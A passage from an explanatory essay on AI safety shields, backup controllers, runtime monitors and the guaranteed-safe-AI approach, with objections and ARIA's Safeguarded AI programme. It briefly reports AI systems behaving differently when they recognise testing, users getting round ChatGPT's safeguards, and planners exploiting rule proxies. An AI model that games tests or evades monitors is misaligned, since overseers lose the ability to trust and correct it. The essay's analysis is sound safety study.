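A three-step check from the moment of failure passes because 20, 30, 40 and 50 are all allowed. But step 4 breaks the rule, and no choice of actions can prevent it.

Running the same check again at every step gives a warning at 30 degrees, three steps before the violation, but the repair still needs four. With *r* repair steps left and a temperature of *T*, the technician can finish in time only if

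*T* + 10*r* < 60.

Avoiding a violation requires a temperature below 10 degrees when the pump fails. A longer horizon is therefore most useful at the design stage. A check that starts in normal operation at 20 degrees and treats the pump's failure as a possible step finds the violation at *k* = 5. The engineers can then add a second pump or shorten the repair to three steps.

The radiation machine with the door is easier to control. From any safe state, the controller can avoid the violation by refusing the one action that would cause it, so it only needs to look one step ahead at each decision. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2021) calls a rule shallow if a safe strategy still existed at most 10 frames before any violation. In Assault, for example, a gun overheats if the player fires too often, and the player can prevent this by holding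 fire at the last moment. In Bowling, by contrast, the ball misses the pins hundreds of frames after the throw that caused the miss.

Giacobbe and colleagues wrote 43 safety rules for Atari games and tested agents trained with five learning methods. All the agents broke 24 of the rules, and only 4 rules held for every agent. The researchers then added a shield, a program that explores every continuation for a few steps and blocks actions that could lead to a violation. Looking three steps ahead was enough to stop the agents from breaking any of the rules classed as simple. But a three-step shield would not block a bad throw in Bowling, because the violation comes more than three steps after the throw.

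*Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021) points out that an agent with such a shield can start in a safe state and still end in a violation if the gap between cause and violation is longer than the horizon. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) illustrates this with a robot that looks two squares ahead. The robot avoids one vat of acid but steps onto a conveyor belt that carries it into another. To address this, the paper adds a learned estimate of the danger beyond the end of each simulated trajectory, but this estimate does not prove that the agent will stay safe.

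Small risks that a shield allows can also add up. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that normally allows an action if the agent can then keep the chance of a violation over the next *h* steps within a limit. To keep the calculation manageable, the shield ignores risks the agent has already taken. Suppose the limit is 1%, and at every step the agent can take a shortcut that causes an accident 1% of the time and is otherwise harmless. Each shortcut passes the check, but after 100 of them the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

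### Plans that end in a safe continuation

Repeated checks do give lasting safety if the planner accepts only plans whose last state has a known safe continuation. Let *F* be a set of allowed states in which a backup controller can keep the machine for ever. The planner accepts a plan of *k* actions if every state along the way is allowed and the last one is in *F*. In a deterministic model, safety then follows by induction:

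1. The planner starts with an accepted plan. If the machine starts in *F*, the backup controller can supply one.
2. The planner carries out the first action of its current plan, which leads to an allowed state.
3. The remaining *k* − 1 actions still lead safely into *F*. One more action, chosen by the backup controller, keeps the machine there. Together they make another acceptable plan of *k* actions.
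4. The planner looks for a better plan. If it finds an acceptable one, it switches to it, and otherwise it keeps the plan from step 3. Either way it holds an accepted plan, and the argument repeats from step 2.

Without the condition on the last state, the third step fails, because the remaining *k* − 1 actions may end in a state where every further action breaks the rule.

Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, applies the same idea to robots with learned policies. Before each action, the program simulates the learned policy's action, then simulates the backup policy from the resulting state for up to *N* steps. If the backup policy reaches *F* without leaving the allowed states, the robot takes the learned policy's action. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over. Bastani proves that a robot that starts in *F* stays safe forever.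 If a simulation runs out of time, the program can safely count it as a failure, though the backup policy may then take over unnecessarily.

The condition can rule out useful behavior. If the reactor's pump can fail at any moment, only temperatures below 10 degrees have a safe continuation, so the planner would have to refuse to run the reactor at 20 degrees even when the pump works. For a robot, the states in *F* may be those in which it stands still. If the backup policy works only in those states, the robot never moves. Bastani therefore adds a recovery policy that brings a moving robot to rest, for example by braking hard in a car.

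Someone also has to supply *F* and the backup controller. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) assumes both are given, and *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), a review of three such methods, also starts from a known *F*. Engineers can learn a safe set from data instead, but Marzari and colleagues note that verifying it is then a separate problem.

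Stopping works as a backup only if it leaves the system in a state that stays safe. If the radiation machine's controller stops acting after beam-start, the beam keeps running. A pole balanced upright on a cart is at rest, but the slightest push topples it, so Bastani needs a controller that actively steadies the pole. His proof for that controller covers only polynomial dynamics. For other dynamics he uses an approximation, which loses the formal guarantee, though he expects it to be accurate enough in practice.

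### Differences between the model and the machine

The induction also assumes that each action does what the model predicts. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) states that formal guarantees hold in an ideal model, and that what they imply about reality depends on how well the model describes it. A model that allows more than the machine can do causes at worst a false alarm, but a proof of safety may be worthless if the machine can do something the model leaves out.

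The interlocked radiation machine, which the earlier checks proved safe at every horizon, could fail in several ways:

| What the model gets wrong | How the door could be open with the beam on |
|---|---|
| Missing action | A service key opens the door whatever the beam is doing |
| Wrong effect | The beam takes a few seconds to fade after beam-stop |
| Outside event | A power cut to the door releases its latch |
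| Adversary | Someone sends the latch a false signal that the beam is off |

In the tests of GARV, missing actions led RoboGuard to accept plans whose hidden routes went through a forbidden area. Wrong effects can come from the translation errors that Dantas and colleagues report, or from simple modelling mistakes, which Shrinah and Eder warn can lead a planner to unsafe plans.

A model learned from data can be accurate on average but wrong in some situations. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not show that such a model is safe to use, because errors in observations, memory or predicted effects can lead to unsafe decisions. Planning may make this problem worse, because a planner that compares thousands of plans is likely to favour those whose predicted outcomes are too optimistic.

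Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give a simple way to include such errors in a bounded result. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a policy proved safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − *ε*)ⁿ.

With an error rate *ε* of 0.1%, the bound is about 98% for 20 steps and 37% for 1,000. It is a lower bound, since many errors do no harm. But *ε* is hard to know, because an error rate measured last year may not hold after people change their behaviour. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues mention that drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them.

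This formula is less reliable against adversaries, because an attacker looks for the situations in which the model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues report that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. A proof about a program usually assumes that the memory and processor work as specified, so it doesn't cover such an attack.

Proofs can still make attacks much harder. In a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. The work involved the operating-system kernel seL4. Nora Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, cites the result as evidence that verification can work outside the laboratory, but adds that the effort of proving such systems correct has scaled poorly with their size.

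### What a runtime monitor can detect

The usual response to these problems is to monitor the system while it runs. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that a self-driving car should continually check whether its model's assumptions still hold, and switch to a backup system when they are about to fail. The backup has its own model, with weaker assumptions about the surroundings, and fewer rules to maintain. If it relied on the same assumptions as the main system, both could fail at the same moment.

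Such a monitor would detect a door that opens when, according to the model, it can't, but only once the door had begun to open, when the beam might already endanger someone outside. In the reactor, a monitor could detect the pump's failure immediately, but the technician would still need five steps. Monitoring, like replanning, therefore works only if a safe continuation still exists when the monitor raises the alarm.

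A monitor also depends on its sensors. The false signal that the beam is off would cause the monitor to fail as well as the latch, unless the monitor had a separate radiation detector.

There is little evidence on how well monitors in planning systems detect departures from a model. The closest measurement in Dantas and colleagues' review is for monitors that enforce rules on the actions of language-model agents. In one study of household agents, monitoring reduced unsafe actions by 65.37%, leaving about a third.

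### When the rule misses the harm

The rule for the radiation machine protects people on the other side of the door but not the patient inside, so a plan that keeps the door shut and leaves the beam on for an hour passes every check. An engineer can add a limit on the dose, but listing everything else that could harm a patient is much harder. Listing the possible harms is harder still for a system that gives advice on any subject.

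Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Engineers often replace a vague idea such as harm with a proxy that is easier to define and measure. The proxy may match people's judgement in ordinary situations but stop matching it once a system optimises for the proxy, an effect known as Goodhart's law. A stronger planner makes this worse because it finds more plans that satisfy a rule's wording but defeat its purpose.

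One possible remedy is a conservative rule, which forbids more than it needs to. For example, a rule might require that an AI system have no incentive to influence the outside world. This would prevent many harms but also make the system much less useful. Learning the rule from human preferences has a different weakness, because most kinds of data fit several sets of preferences, no matter how much data is collected.

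Rules for a whole system can be easier to write than rules for its parts. Nobody has a complete formal definition of a pedestrian in a camera image, but "the car must not hit anyone" can be stated in terms of positions and speeds. A proof of that rule still has to account for errors in the camera system.

### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers should extend such guarantees to AI systems in general, an approach they call guaranteed safe AI. It has three components:

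- **World model:** a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
- **Safety specification:** a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- **Verifier:** a program that proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it does not.

In a planning task, the corresponding parts are the actions and initial state, the safety constraint, and the solver. The world model is far more ambitious, though, because it has to include every future effect relevant to the specification.

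Dalrymple and colleagues' main argument is that testing can't justify high confidence. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A system might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

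The comparison is a good argument for using models but a weaker one for expecting proofs, because a failure rate of 0.4% is still an estimate from experience. Dalrymple and colleagues would accept a sound upper limit on the probability of failure instead of a proof that failure is impossible. That limit would also depend on the world model, so most of the dispute is about whether anyone can build a good enough world model.

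### Objections and replies

*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, is by a developer of software-testing tools who likes formal verification but thinks its advocates claim too much. The talk's first objection is that even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. By comparison, the neural policies in the experiments had at most 64 neurons in each hidden layer.

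In Dalrymple and colleagues' approach, however, the verifier can check the system's output, as the checkers for language models' plans do, so no proof about the network is required. This answers the objection when a system produces a complete plan or program before any of it is carried out. It helps less with a conversation, where the harm may depend on what someone does with an answer weeks later.

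The talk's second objection is that a world model does not solve the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. The speaker would rather spend that effort asking directly what could go wrong and why. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) similarly argues that if an agent's model of the world is wrong in a basic way, a policy can pass the verifier and still be catastrophic. The paper adds that checking one fixed policy against one fixed model does not cover an agent that keeps learning, since its later experience may lead it to settle into harmful behaviour.

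To the objection that the world is too complex to model, Dalrymple and colleagues have three replies:

1. The world model can include its own uncertainty, so a less reliable model gives a weaker guarantee.
2. An AI system can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that sufficiently accurate models are possible.
3. Every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

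The first reply is right, but the guarantee may become too weak to be useful. The second seems the least convincing, because showing that none of the system's possible actions causes harm is harder than predicting that one plan will work, which is all an attacker needs to do. The third is a sound defence of writing assumptions down, but it doesn't show that the assumptions can be made accurate enough for a guarantee.

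People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both accurate and understandable, so they suggest allowing for a whole set of possible behaviours and proving safety for each. This is an over-approximation, so it can cause false alarms. If the model lets a person do anything with a piece of advice, almost no advice will pass. *AI and World Models* (2026) argues that world models need to cover social and mental life as well as physics, and that developers should build them with symbolic methods or ordinary software engineering so that they can prove the models' properties. That would make the models easier to inspect, but people would still have to describe social life in explicit rules.

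What a proof about a DNA synthesis machine guarantees depends on the specification. In the talk, the speaker criticises a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that synthesis machines should have to prove each DNA sequence safe for humans, and says this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dalrymple and colleagues list a more modest goal among the easier tasks: a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If those pathogens are a fixed list of sequences, the proof concerns the machine and the list and needs no model of the human body, but it doesn't protect against dangerous sequences missing from the list.

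### Changes to the British programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been testing these ideas through its Safeguarded AI programme, which David Dalrymple directed at first. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. The organisers hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

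In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained why the programme had dropped its plan to fund a team to develop specialised AI. General AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. The programme moved towards a broader set of tools for modelling and proof. His leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems.

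By May 2026, Nora Ammann was programme director. Her revised plan moves £18 million from the cancelled work to the tools and makes cybersecurity the first area of application. According to the plan, timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. Neither document gives the difficulty of modelling the world as a reason for the change. Still, starting with cybersecurity avoids much of that difficulty, because a program's code already describes precisely what it should do on working hardware.

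The revised plan also discusses some of the critics' concerns. As AI systems write more of the proofs, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to understand and review. Someone who receives a proof also needs a reason to believe that it is about the system in front of them. She writes that how much AI can help still depends on how reliable and well aligned it is. A small, trusted proof checker can catch a false proof from an unreliable system, but it cannot check whether the proved property is the one people wanted.
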